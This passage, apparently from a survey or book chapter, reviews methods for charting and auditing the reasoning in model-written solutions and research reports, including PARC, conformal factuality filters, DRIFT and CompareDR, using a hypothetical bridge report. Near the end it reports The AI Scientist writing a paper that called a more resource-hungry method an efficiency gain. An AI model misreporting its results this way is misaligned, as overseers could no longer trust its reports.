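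A comparison of two agent programs on the travel questions supports the earlier rule of checking claims with many dependents first. Both programs used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Snowflake's CoCo lost 30 percent of the available points, all through isolated failures. OpenAI's Codex lost 41 percent, with 23 percent from isolated failures and the rest from errors that spread. CoCo had described each image before it chose the groups, and it never got the grouping question wrong in a way that spoiled other answers. The programs also differ in other ways, so this was not a controlled test of extra care with shared results.

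### From reuse to cause

Part of the gap between the 26 percent in this study and the 0.2 to 1.8 percent of actions in DeepHalluBench arises because Kłeczek and colleagues divided by failed answers, while Zhan and colleagues divided by all actions. The 66 answers that inherited a wrong result are 9.5 percent of all 696 answers. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in what each study counted and in the kind of work involved. In the business tasks, 15 of the 58 questions produced results that other questions needed. A set of unrelated questions would have had almost no inherited errors, and a tightly argued report might have more.

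A record of an agent's work can show that it reused a wrong result, for example by grouping images wrongly and then planning a budget from those groups. This is often enough for an overseer with one faulty report, because a plan based on the wrong groups is unsupported. But the record does not show that the plan would have been right with the correct groups, since the agent might also have misread the budget question. Kłeczek and colleagues attributed each failure only to the earliest stage that went wrong, which can hide a second fault. Correcting the 34 errors that spread would therefore probably recover less than the 28.5 percent of lost points attributed to reuse.

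Counts of neighboring claims are even weaker evidence, because they do not show that the later claim was based on the earlier one. To find out what an error caused, someone would have to correct it and rerun the rest, as in the test suggested for the date in the bridge report. That is hard with agents that search the live web, since the pages and search results may have changed. It would be much easier with the invented businesses, where the data stay the same and one run through all three sets of questions cost $47 on average.

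## Programs that chart step-by-step mathematics

Most tests of programs that draw dependency graphs use mathematics, because it is the easiest case. A step in a written solution usually relies on one or two earlier lines, and a checker can redo it without consulting a source. Researchers also know the right final answer, so they can tell which solutions went wrong. A program that can't chart a page of algebra probably can't chart a research report, but success with algebra is much weaker evidence that it can.

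### Finding the premises of each step

Mukherjee and colleagues turn a solution into what they call a Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chain, or PARC, in three stages:

1. For each step, a language model lists the earlier steps that it relies on. The question itself counts as step 0.
2. A model checks each step on its own for wrong calculations. It then checks the step for faulty logic, seeing only the step and its premises.
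3. A graph search goes through the steps that passed. If a step has a faulty premise, the search labels it an accumulation error, the researchers' name for an inherited error. That step then counts as a faulty premise for later ones.

The second stage hides most of the solution from the model because irrelevant text distracts models and they tend to call a step correct when they read it within a whole solution.

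To test the method, Mukherjee and colleagues built PERL, a dataset of 607 solutions to school and competition problems written by Llama 3.1 8B. Of these, 203 had the right final answer and 214 had a wrong one. The other 190 had been right until GPT-4o inserted a mistake and adjusted the later steps to match. OpenAI's o1-preview labeled the premises and errors. The researchers checked 71 samples and disagreed with four of the premise labels and five of the error labels.

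Of the 1,505 faulty steps in PERL, 741 were inherited errors. Because PERL includes planted mistakes, this is a poor estimate of how often models inherit errors in ordinary use. But a checker that caught every original error in PERL and no inherited ones would miss about half of the faulty steps.

A model can find the premises in two ways. In the *aggregative* method, the model gets all the earlier steps and lists every premise at once. In the *dyadic* method, it checks one pair of steps at a time, so a seven-step solution takes 21 questions instead of seven. *Precision* is the share of the premises a model names that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the real premises that it names. On correct school-level solutions, switching from the aggregative to the dyadic method raised GPT-4o's recall from 94 to 99 percent but lowered its precision from 89 to 75 percent. On solutions with planted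 errors, the dyadic method was worse on both measures.

The dyadic method often listed a premise of a premise as a direct premise. In the bridge report, this would be like drawing an arrow straight from C2 to C6. Such links lower precision but do little harm in tracing errors, because C6 depends on C2 anyway.

The table gives results for the aggregative method, in percent:

| Model | School problems: precision | School problems: recall | Competition problems: precision | Competition problems: recall |
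|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66 | 89 | 51 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81 | 98 | 70 | 97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67 | 64 | 56 | 60 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 84 | 95 | 73 | 89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73 | 86 | 58 | 69 |
| GPT-4o | 86 | 94 | 69 | 90 |

Mukherjee and colleagues consider recall more important, because an extra premise still leaves a step checkable, while a missing one does not. Suppose a program misses the arrow from C2 to C4. The checker must then judge whether the deck is past its service life, given only that such decks last about 30 years. If it rejects C4, it flags the wrong claim. If it accepts C4, the graph search can't get from C2 to C4, so C4, C6, C7 and C10 all stay unmarked even after someone finds the 2011 record. The route from C2 to C10 has four arrows. If a program has an independent 90 percent chance of finding each one, it has only about a 66 percent chance of finding the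 whole route.

Low precision is also a problem, though a smaller one. A spurious arrow from C1 to C4 would only give the checker an extra line to read, but it would matter more when someone had to decide which claims to withdraw. If the opening date in C1 turned out to be wrong, someone following that arrow would withdraw C4 and three later claims unnecessarily.

### How much the premises help

Mukherjee and colleagues report in their summary that checking steps against their premises identifies errors 6 to 16 percentage points more accurately than checking them with the whole solution in view. Their detailed results vary more widely. Qwen 2.5 72B gained 17 points on school problems, GPT-4o gained only 4 on one of the other problem sets, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 5 on competition problems.

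The largest gains were on inherited errors. The next table shows how often two models labeled each kind of step correctly in school-level solutions that had gone wrong without any planting:

| Model and what it saw | Correct steps | Original errors | Inherited errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, whole solution | 97% | 61% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 89% | 75% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, whole solution | 96% | 48% | 13% |
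| GPT-4o, premises only | 94% | 55% | 45% |

The gain on inherited errors probably comes mostly from the graph search, which applies the label mechanically. The comparison also favors PARC somewhat, because a model that read the whole solution and labeled an inherited error as ordinary got no credit, although its warning would still have helped a reader.

Even with PARC, GPT-4o mislabeled more than half of the inherited errors. Its score on these errors was no better, at 42 percent, when the researchers gave it the premises from PERL's labels instead of its own. The weak point was therefore checking the steps rather than identifying their premises. The graph search can only start from an original error the checker has caught.

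False alarms spread the same way. When the checker rejects a sound step, the search also rejects everything that depends on it. On competition solutions with the right final answer, PARC reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 99 to 92 percent and Llama 3.1 8B's from 91 to 51 percent. Planted errors were also easier to find than natural ones. On school problems, GPT-4o with PARC scored 87 percent on solutions with planted errors and 65 percent on those with natural ones, which is another reason not to rely only on planted errors.

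Newer models also have difficulty checking harder mathematics. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), people spent more than 500 hours labeling the steps of solutions by leading models. A specialized checker scored 37.3 on this test, down from 78.3 on an older test of finding errors. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones, the latter nearly always because it was too strict.

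Splitting a proof into parts helps in some cases. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a method that rewrites a proof as separate modules and checks each one. The method caught every known error in more of the mathematics papers tested than the baseline did, but in about the same number of Hard2Verify proofs.

### The bridge report as input

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes flawed proofs that deceived a model by presenting false mathematical facts it knew nothing about in a rigorous format. C2 is a similar fault because it is a false fact, not a bad deduction.

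A PARC program could probably find the premises of C4, C6, C7, C9 and C10. The other five claims have no premises in the report. C2 contains no calculation to redo, and the program would have nothing to compare the date with, so it would probably pass the claim. It would then pass C4, which follows from C2 and C3, and perhaps the whole report.

Telling the program to reject every claim without premises would not solve this, because it would reject C1, C3, C5 and C8 along with C2. PARC has no equivalent of Wigmore's squares for sources. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) proposes a better format for questions that a model answers from given passages. Each point in the graph holds a smaller question, its answer and a list of the passages that support it, so the list for C2 would be empty.

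*Graph of Verification* (2025) checks each starting claim against the problem statement before checking any step that uses it. This works for puzzles, where the problem states every fact the solver needs. For the bridge report, a program would have to check the starting claims against the town's records instead.

C6 poses a different problem because the report never states the rule behind it. A strict checker would call C6 an original error, and the graph search would then mark C7 and C10 as inherited errors. The recommendation would rightly lose its support, but C2 would still look sound. The *VeriCoT* method (2025) checks whether a step's premises, including commonsense ones, have grounds. This could reveal the missing rule, but someone would still have to judge whether the rule is true.

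PARC is more useful once an auditor has found the 2011 record and marked C2 false by hand. The graph search then flags only the four claims that depend on C2. It would flag too many if the report also contained the builder's quotation, because it flags any step with a faulty premise, even when another reason would support the step by itself.

### Deleting claims until the rest is probably sound

Rubin-Toles and colleagues don't try to diagnose each step. Their program deletes doubtful claims until the remaining text has a chosen probability of being free of errors. It aims at coherent factuality, the standard introduced earlier. For an ordered list of claims $y_1,\dots,y_n$ that answers a question $X$, with $C_{\text{true}}$ as the body of accepted knowledge, the formal condition is:

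$$\text{for every } i,\quad y_i \text{ is deducible from } (y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}),\ X \text{ and } C_{\text{true}}$$

GPT-4o draws a *deducibility graph*, whose arrows show what each claim depends on. These graphs don't show whether a claim is true, because they have no point that represents accepted knowledge. In an ideal graph, every sound claim would trace back to such a point, and the program could keep those claims and delete the rest.

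The program therefore gives each claim a risk score. In the simplest version, a model writes five other answers to the same question, and a claim's risk is the share of those answers that omit it. The program deletes every claim whose risk is above a threshold, then every claim that depends on a deleted one, directly or through other claims. If only one of five new bridge reports gives the date as 1988, C2 has a risk of 0.8, and a threshold of 0.5 removes it. The program then also deletes C4, C6, C7 and C10, which depend on C2, however often they appear in the other reports. But if all five reports repeated the false date, C2 would have a risk of zero and would stay.

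To choose the threshold, the researchers use *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that calibrates a rule on examples with known answers. They had 50 such examples, and people judged whether the claims in them were sound. For each example, the program finds the lowest threshold at which an error gets through. To reach 90 percent, it sorts these 50 limits and sets the threshold for new answers just below the fifth lowest. Only the four examples with lower limits would then let an error through. For $n$ calibration examples and an accepted error rate $\alpha$, the guarantee is:

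$$P(\text{the filtered answer is coherently factual})\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

If the graphs are good and every unfiltered answer contains an error, this probability is also at most $1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$, or about 92 percent here.

The lower limit holds even if the graphs are poor, provided that people judged the filtered calibration answers directly. But the new question must come from the same population as the calibration questions, so a threshold set on algebra problems gives no guarantee for bridge reports.

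The 90 percent is also an average over answers, not the share of claims that are true or the chance that a particular answer is sound. About one filtered answer in ten may still contain an error, and the error rate may be much higher for some kinds of question than for others. An empty answer counts as a success, because it contains no false claim. With 50 calibration examples, any target stricter than about 98 percent would force the program to delete everything.

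### What the filter keeps

In the geometry solution described earlier, the model had to find $p+q$ from points on a line. It correctly found $p=8$ but failed to subtract 5 when solving for $q$, getting −16.5 instead of −21.5. Its final answer, −8.5, was an inherited error. The coherent filter removed both faulty claims but kept the slope expression that a claim-by-claim filter had deleted. Instead, the coherent filter removed another true claim that the remaining claims did not need.

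On mathematics problems, Rubin-Toles and colleagues report that their coherent filter kept about 80 percent of claims at 90 percent factuality and nearly 90 percent of claims at 85 percent. Mohri and Hashimoto's 2024 claim-by-claim filter missed its target when people judged its output by the coherent standard, and its answers were no more complete than the coherent filter's. With a target of 90 percent, 64 percent of the error-free answers from either filter contained the correct final answer.

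The researchers also asked the model to complete the filtered answers. Its error rate, originally 28 percent of the questions, fell to 11 percent when it worked from coherent text and to 17 percent when it worked from claims filtered separately. Keeping a claim's premises beside it therefore seems to help whoever continues the work.

*Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* later reported a test in which the same filter deleted much more. GPT-5-mini wrote solutions to 202 competition problems, with an average of 7.3 claims per solution. At a 90 percent target, the filter kept an average of 3.3 claims per solution, or 46 percent. Since 81 percent of the solutions had no errors before filtering, it deleted more than half of the claims to raise the error-free share by about nine points.

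In one case it deleted all 12 claims of a correct solution because the model had used an uncommon method that it rarely repeated in its other answers. A scoring rule that learned from 30 features of each claim kept nine of the 12, and an average of 6.0 claims per solution overall. Two of its strongest signals were a claim's position in the solution and its connections to other claims. The researchers warn that the rule may not work on reasoning that is well organized but wrong, like that in the bridge report.

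Filtering can also happen while the model is still writing. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds claims to the graph one at a time and stops when a risk score for the whole graph crosses a calibrated threshold. At a 90 percent target, the method kept 35 percent of claims on competition problems and 25 percent on questions about world knowledge. If it worked through the bridge report in order and stopped at C2, it would keep only C1, much like the old practice of discarding everything after the first mistake.

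Wang and colleagues also offer the opposite guarantee, *no-miss*, under which at least 90 percent of answers keep every true claim. This might suit an auditor who worries about losing something important, but about a quarter of the claims kept on the world-knowledge questions were false.

### An extension to science problems

Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, apply coherent factuality to scientific reasoning. Their program checks each statement as the model writes it, using fixed rules for things like conservation of energy and a language model for the rest. If a statement fails, the model returns to the last verified text and tries another continuation. On PhyX, a set of physics problems with pictures, they report that 91.7 percent of the output was scientifically valid, compared with 76.8 percent for GPT-4 alone. They also report that their method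 kept 80 percent of claims at a 90 percent target, compared with 65 percent for a claim-by-claim filter.

These figures should be read with caution. The paper says in one place that Claude 4 drew the graphs and in another that they were made from fixed templates. Its tables give two different accuracies for the full system on the same mathematics problems. Some passages, including the account of a failed attempt to draw graphs for biographies, repeat the 2025 paper by Rubin-Toles and colleagues almost word for word, so it is hard to tell which experiments are new.

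Even if the figures are right, they don't show that the graph helped. On PhyX, a version with the running checks but no graph scored 53.1 percent for correct answers and 92.1 percent for validity, while the full system scored 50.1 and 91.7. Mo and colleagues tested short problems with definite answers, so the results are also weak evidence about scientific articles or reports.

### From solutions to reports

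The 2025 filter did badly on world-knowledge questions, which are closer to a research report than algebra is. Wang and colleagues found that it kept an average of 17 percent of the claims and often returned nothing.

Part of the difficulty is that claims in prose often only partly support each other. Cracks are some evidence that a deck is worn out, but they don't prove it. PARC and coherent factuality both require a yes-or-no judgment. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) describes a method called ARES that instead estimates each claim's probability, averaging over the ways earlier claims might be sound or unsound. If C2 has a probability of 0.6, C4 follows from it with probability 0.9, and nothing else supports C4, then C4 gets the 0.54 calculated earlier. But somebody has to supply the 0.6, so ARES can't discover that C2 is doubtful.

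Unstated warrants are harder to handle. Under Mukherjee and colleagues' strict definition of premises, C6 has none, because no set of earlier claims is enough to verify it. A program can make the step checkable by supplying the missing rule, but the writer may never have had that rule in mind.

The conformal guarantee is harder to meet for a long report, because a single error anywhere counts as a failure. Like the 100-step argument described earlier, a long report probably contains an error even when each claim is very likely true. To reach 90 percent, a filter would have to delete many sound claims. Someone would also have to label a collection of similar reports first, which a council with one report about one bridge cannot do. Rubin-Toles and colleagues found that GPT-4o already struggled to draw graphs for longer mathematical answers.

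PARC's method of listing premises seems more likely to carry over, because it needs no calibration examples. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool that uses GPT-5 and a prompt very similar to PARC's to find the premises in a model's written reasoning. An auditor could draw the arrows from such a list, check the sources separately, and use the graph search to mark the claims that depend on any claim that failed. PERL does not show how accurate the arrows would be in a report, where even careful people may disagree about whether C6 depends on C4.

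## Programs that chart research runs and reports

PARC would probably pass C2 because it has nothing to compare the date with. If an auditor has the record of a research run, which includes what the agent found and read, a program can search that material for anything that supports the date. DRIFT, which *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* introduced in June 2026, works this way. Other programs have only the finished report.

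### How DRIFT audits a run

DRIFT tracks claims through a run, because asking a model to read the whole run and list the errors works badly. The model may flag ordinary exploration, concentrate on the final answer, or miss an early unsupported claim that shaped everything after it. DRIFT receives the question and the text of each span in order, but not the right answer. A language model then works through four stages.

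In the first stage, the model builds a ledger of the claims that matter to the answer. Each entry has six parts:

$$c_k=(a_k,\ i_k,\ b_k,\ U_k,\ \tau_k,\ \sigma_k)$$

Here $a_k$ is the claim, $i_k$ is the span that introduces it, $b_k$ is the span where it first matters to later work, and $U_k$ is the set of later spans that use it. The last two parts give the type of claim and how firmly the agent holds it, from "exploratory" to "finalized". Recording $i_k$ and $b_k$ separately helps distinguish guesses from commitments. A claim is exploratory if the agent only types a candidate's name into a search box, and it becomes consequential when the agent treats the candidate as settled.

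In the second stage, the model compares each consequential claim with the record and gives it one of four grades:

| Grade | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Direct | Evidence that establishes the decisive point |
| Weak | Related evidence that leaves the decisive point implied, partial or unchecked |
| Missing | No evidence for the claim |
| Conflicting | Evidence against the claim |

Claims with any grade but "direct" go on to six kinds of specialist checks, which cover entities, constraints in the question, evidence, search coverage, calculations and the agent's procedure. The second stage deliberately sends on too many claims so that it misses few real errors. The specialist checks then dismiss the harmless ones, such as a claim that the agent later corrected or abandoned. They can also attribute an error to a different span, for example to the note in which the agent first stated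 a search result as fact rather than to the earlier search.

The last stage traces the remaining suspect claims back to the spans that introduced and used them. A span is marked as an error only if the claim is poorly supported and the agent committed to it, for instance by building later reasoning on it, calculating from it, giving up because of it or putting it in the answer. The model is instructed to use this stage mainly to remove false alarms, and to leave the list unchanged when in doubt. The output gives a first error and any follow-up errors.

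### The false date in the ledger

Suppose that a research agent wrote the bridge report, and that the 1988 date first appeared in its notes on the bridge's history. DRIFT's entry for C2 might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The town last replaced the deck in 1988 |
| Introduced | Notes on the bridge's history |
| First matters | The step that calls the deck past its service life (C4) |
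| Later uses | C4, C6, C7 and C10 |
| Type | Evidence |
| Status | Finalized, because the recommendation relies on it |

The grade for C2's support would depend on what the agent had read. It would be "missing" if no page mentioned a replacement, "weak" if a search result mentioned "works on the bridge" in 1988 without saying what they were, and "conflicting" if the agent had opened the record of the 2011 replacement and ignored it. In all three cases DRIFT could mark the notes as the first error, which PARC could not do.

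But if the agent had read a web page that wrongly gave 1988, support would be direct and C2 would pass. DRIFT compares claims only with the run, so an auditor would still need the town's own records to catch the error.

The division into first and follow-up errors resembles the one between original and inherited errors, but a follow-up error can also be original. In the snooker run described earlier, DRIFT would list the confusion between winner and loser as a follow-up error, although it was not inherited from an earlier one.

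The ledger also has less structure than a good argument diagram. It lists the spans that use a claim without grouping premises, so it can't show that the builder's quotation would support C7 even without C2. The instructions also specify only three to five claims per run, which would leave out at least half of the ten in the bridge report. That may be enough to find what went wrong with one answer, but not to decide which parts of a long report to withdraw.

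### Results on TELBench

TELBench contains 1,000 of the annotated runs, with about 12 spans each. The researchers classed 600 as easy and 400 as hard. The hard runs are longer, or have subtler errors among more harmless exploration. The comparison included plain prompting, in which a model reads the run once and lists the errors, and two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The table gives first-error accuracy, the percentage of runs in which each method correctly identified the earliest faulty span:

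| Model | Plain prompting | Codex | Claude Code | DRIFT | Easy runs, plain → DRIFT | Hard runs, plain → DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.3 | 6.4 | 9.9 | 23.7 | 16.0 → 34.5 | 1.8 → 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.9 | 15.6 | 17.5 | 20.8 | 21.5 → 29.8 | 5.0 → 7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.3 | 11.9 | 14.9 | 24.1 | 15.7 → 32.2 | 4.8 → 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7 | 15.7 | 14.2 | 19.9 | 20.5 → 27.2 | 8.5 → 9.0 |

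DRIFT was the best method with every model, but it still missed the first error at least three times out of four. On hard runs it found it 7 to 12 percent of the time. Picking one of 12 spans at random would find it about 8 percent of the time, so DRIFT is of little use for this task on hard runs.

DRIFT was much better at finding faulty spans in general, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) between 48 and 55, compared with 22 to 34 for plain prompting. According to the paper's summary, DRIFT improves both measures by up to 30 percentage points. That fits the F1 scores, but the largest gain in first-error accuracy was 13.4 points over all runs and 18.5 points on easy ones. On hard runs, roughly two thirds of the spans DRIFT flagged were faulty, but it found only 31 to 41 percent of the faulty ones. An auditor could reasonably start reading backward from a flagged span, but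 should not take a lack of flags as proof that a run is sound.

When the researchers added the stages one at a time, the ledger brought the largest gain. Codex and Claude Code improved some results and worsened others. Together, these findings suggest that tracking claims helps more than giving a model a longer procedure. DRIFT used 1.6 to 4.7 times as many tokens as plain prompting.

Two of the runs described earlier show where the simpler methods failed. In the snooker run, most of them flagged only the confusion between winner and loser. DRIFT found all four faulty spans, including the first, when it ran on Claude or DeepSeek. In the run about the siege of Leningrad, plain prompting often reported no errors, probably because the final answer was right.

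Some of the misses may come from disagreement about when a guess becomes a commitment. The experts marked the snooker agent's first span as an error because it introduced the 2021 final as a "likely candidate" before checking the other conditions. Their rules exempt tentative hypotheses, so a careful reader might have started the chain two spans later, when the agent called the match a strong candidate.

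Newer models still struggle to find the earliest error in a failed run. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 tools for searching the records of 33 failed TELBench runs. Opus found the earliest error in three runs and GPT-5.5 in six. The researchers think models settle too early on a plausible diagnosis, so over three further turns they told each model to challenge its answer and look for evidence it had not yet examined. The totals rose to five and eight, a gain of only two runs each, but the same method also helped on two other sets of long records. On short records, where the models had already seen most of the evidence, extra turns often made them abandon a correct answer.

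### Graphs of finished reports

Most readers have a report but not the record of the research behind it. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a program that draws a graph from the report alone. The program is meant for comparing research reports on the same question, but an auditor could use the graph to trace an error.

GPT-5.5 reads the whole report in one pass and extracts its claims. It labels each as a reported input, an assumption, an inference, a recommendation or a qualification, and attaches any conditions, the passages that state it and the citations in them. It then links the claims with four kinds of relation:

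- *Support* means that one or more premises give a reason for a conclusion. The model also marks whether the inference needs the premises or whether they only contribute to it.
- *Qualification* narrows the scope of a claim.
- *Rebuttal* challenges a claim.
- *Synthesis* collects several considerations in a summary or recommendation, without treating them as proof.

The instructions address several of the earlier problems with arrows. A relation can have several premises that work together, so C2 and C3 could support C4 as linked premises. The builder's quotation could support C7 through a separate relation. The model must not count a repeated claim as a new reason, and it must mark any link that the report only implies. It must not invent missing reasoning, so the chart should leave a visible gap where the unstated rule behind C6 would go.

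A citation in the graph shows only that the report cites a source. A separate program checks some of the sources. This program found that a Gemini report on removing alcohol from wine described equipment called a spinning cone column but cited a study of a different process, GoLo. Like the law professor's article in Deloitte's report, the cited study was real but did not support the sentence. The program also made mistakes, such as lowering scores because it could not open a source.

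CompareDR covers 40 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, and 360 reports from nine research agents. The graphs help a model compare two reports on the same task. The program combines these comparisons with separate scores for each report, using 1,099 criteria that people reviewed beforehand. ChatGPT Deep Research came first with 83.1 points out of 100, followed by Meituan's LongCat-DeepResearch with 82.6 and Kimi with 78.9. Claude Research scored 66.9, Gemini Deep Research 51.2 and Qwen 38.5. LongCat had the best score for reasoning, 82.6 against ChatGPT's 74.8. Several of the CompareDR researchers also worked on LongCat, which is a reason for an independent group to repeat the comparison.

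The program chose the same report as a human reviewer in 69 of 80 pairs. That is good agreement, but the graphs may have contributed little to it. When Wu and colleagues replaced them with summaries linked to passages, the program agreed with the reviewer on 67 pairs, as did a model that read both reports in full. A difference of two pairs could easily be chance. The program also missed all seven pairs that the reviewer called a tie. Agreement on individual criteria ranged from 59 percent for which report had better evidence to 79 percent for which had better reasoning.

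These figures measure whether the program picks the same report as a person, not whether its arrows are right. A program could miss the arrow from C2 to C4 and still correctly pick another report on the bridge. Testing the arrows would require comparing them with graphs that people drew of the same reports.

### Missing warrants and broken links

*ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) examines the steps between claims more directly but does not draw a graph. People or models compare two reports on the same question on eight dimensions of logical quality, including three from Toulmin's account of argument: whether the evidence is sufficient, whether the warrants are explicit, and whether the conclusions have suitable qualifiers. The test does not assess whether the facts are true, so a reviewer who followed it strictly could penalize C2 only for having no support, not for being false.

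Zhao and colleagues analyzed reports that often lost these comparisons and found that models frequently left out the warrant. One market report claimed that growth in the biomedical industry had increased demand for devices that break open cells. It didn't identify which laboratory work was growing, why that work needed more of these devices or who was buying them. It also attributed demand to government support without naming a grant or regulation that would lead to a purchase. The step to C6 in the bridge report also lacks a warrant.

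Another report, on whether to leave a job for a funded doctorate at Princeton, discussed the financial risks and then the career benefits. It joined the two parts with "therefore", but the second part used nothing from the first. A program that drew arrows based on words like "therefore" would show a link that isn't in the argument. The researchers give examples of these faults but no count, so it is unclear how common they are.

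People agreed fairly well about such faults when they had detailed criteria. Three experts compared 200 pairs of reports. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on which report was better was 0.37 without criteria and 0.71 with criteria written for each pair. For warrants alone, it was 0.73. This is encouraging for argument diagrams, though agreeing on which of two reports explains its steps better is easier than agreeing on whether a particular arrow belongs in a diagram.

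The researchers also trained a model, LogicJudge, to make the comparisons. It matched the experts on 73 to 75 percent of pairs in the three question sets. A match counted only if LogicJudge gave the same verdict whichever report came first. The best existing model on each set did only slightly worse, with scores from 70 to 74 percent. In the smallest set, which had 102 pairs, LogicJudge led by one pair.

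When LogicJudge ranked 16 models as report writers, o3 and GPT-5 did relatively well on evidence and warrants, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on organization. But LogicJudge was trained on verdicts from these same three models, so it may favor their writing.

In a further experiment, the researchers damaged one aspect of a report's logic at a time and asked a model to choose between the damaged and original versions. DeepSeek-V3 chose the damaged version most often. OpenAI's o3, a model trained for long reasoning, was unusually likely to prefer a report with a missing warrant or a broken link between neighboring passages. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such models fill the gap themselves and then judge the repaired argument. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the difficulty with C6. A model that supplies the unstated rule "cracks in an old deck come from age" will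 find nothing wrong with the step. An auditor who uses a model to look for missing warrants should therefore make it quote the sentence that states each warrant.

Models also tended to prefer longer reports when the logic was the same, and a more elaborate structure or the mere appearance of evidence sometimes misled them.

### Who checks the chart

If a model draws the chart, the chart also has to be checked, usually by another model. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that a reviewing model often works from the same evidence as the writer, so it can confirm that a report is consistent while missing the error they share.

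Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, compared a model with an exact program, which applies fixed rules and always gives the same result for the same input. They started with graphs that people had drawn of 112 short argumentative texts and made 404 defective versions, each with one planted structural defect. Gemini 3.7 Flash examined each defective graph and each original three times.

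| | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Exact program |
|---|---|---|
| Missing field found | 96% | 100% |
| Duplicate identifier found | 100% | 100% |
| Arrow to a nonexistent item found | 100% | 100% |
| Loop of mutual support found | 97% | 100% |
| Correct graphs rejected | 9.8% | 0% |
| Verdict changed on identical input (correct graphs) | 6.2% | 0% |
| Typical time per graph | 2.8 seconds | About 0.001 seconds |

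The model's detection rates count a defect as found if at least one of the three readings caught it. Although these rates look excellent, false alarms matter more when few charts are defective. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 charts have a structural defect. At these rates, the model would catch about 49 of them but also reject about 93 of the 950 correct charts, so about two thirds of the charts it rejected would be correct.

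The model wrongly objected to 13.8 percent of the correct graphs that contained an exception (a premise that blocks an argument) and to 5.6 percent of the correct graphs without one. In some of the graphs with an exception, it had treated the exception as support. Pollock's undercutting defeaters are exceptions of this kind, so a model may be least reliable at checking the objections that make an argument diagram more useful than plain arrows.

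The exact program's perfect score was guaranteed, because Bąba and Chudziak planted only defects that it was built to detect. The graphs were small, with three to ten items, and the researchers tested only one model. Models may do worse on the graph of a long report. The experiment supports using exact programs for structural checks, but it did not include the most damaging faults in a chart of a report, such as a missing or mistaken arrow.

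For the bridge report, the work could divide like this:

| Possible fault | What can catch it |
|---|---|
| An arrow leads to a claim that is not on the chart | Exact program |
| C4 and C6 support only each other | Exact program |
| The report does not contain the words on the chart | Exact program |
| C2 has neither a source nor a premise | Exact program |
| The chart has an objection about poor concrete but no reply | Exact program |
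| The chart lacks the arrow from C2 to C4 | Judgment |
| The source for C3 concerns another kind of deck | Judgment, after reading the source |
| The step to C6 relies on a doubtful rule | Judgment, preferably an engineer's |

An exact program can only apply rules that someone has written down. In a second experiment, Gemini labeled each argument with its type of reasoning, such as an appeal to an expert. The instructions mentioned Walton's types but did not list the permitted labels. In 24 of the 112 graphs, Gemini used at least one label that was not a type of reasoning. The exact program could not catch these labels because it had no list to check them against. With a list, it could have caught them, but it still could not have checked whether a permitted label was the right one.

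An exact program could also catch simple arithmetic errors if the report stored its figures in a usable form. One ReportLogic example divides Chinese households into nine income classes, and the shares it gives for just eight of them add up to about 106 percent.

Bąba and Chudziak propose running exact checks first, then a program that works out whether the main claim survives the objections on the chart. Models would review only what remains, and people would decide what the models cannot settle. The researchers have not yet built the second step or tested the whole sequence.

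Tracing errors through a correct chart needs no judgment. Software engineers already do this when they prove that a program meets its specification. *Using Proof Dependencies to Manage Verification Projects* (2026) describes a tool that can list every assumption behind a result, or every result that depends on an assumption. In the bridge report, the first query would trace C10 back to C2, and the second would list C2's four dependents.

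### Reports written as linked arguments

All of these programs try to recover a structure that the writer never recorded. Several researchers propose that models record it as they write, which would give auditors something like the stored reasons in a truth maintenance system.

Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, sets out a design for decisions that regulators may review, such as whether someone qualifies for a public benefit. The model first drafts a graph whose points include claims, rules, evidence, assumptions and steps of inference. An exact program then applies five tests:

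1. Every claim has at least one piece of evidence, or a label that calls it an assumption and sends it to a person for approval.
2. The evidence comes from an approved kind of source.
3. The graph includes every step that the rules require.
4. No claims contradict each other unless the graph shows the conflict.
5. Every part that a model wrote has a record of how the model produced it.

If the draft fails a test, the program reports the fault and the model or a person repairs it. C2 would fail the first test. After the repair, the council would see either a source for the date or a warning that the date was an assumption.

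The fifth test requires a *provenance record*, which identifies the model version, its instructions, the documents it retrieved and any human edits. Moghaddam would store this in W3C PROV, a standard format for recording how people and programs produced something. Outsiders could have used such a record to check Deloitte's account of when its staff used AI.

An ordinary log of an agent's actions is not enough to trace a false claim. Rasheed and colleagues describe a run in which The AI Scientist, a system that designs experiments and writes papers, was asked to make training use fewer resources without losing accuracy. Its new method was more accurate but used more resources, and its paper still presented the method as an improvement in efficiency. A log would contain the resource figures but would not link them to the claim they contradict.

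Four measures have been proposed for research agents: how many claims have links to evidence, whether the evidence supports them, whether the report shows conflicts, and how much work an audit takes. An exact program can compute the first, but somebody has to read the sources to assess the second.

Parts of this idea already exist in systems that researchers have described:

- *Argus* (2026) presents a research agent that builds a shared graph of evidence and tentative claims as it searches. After each round it looks for claims with too little support and sends out new searches.
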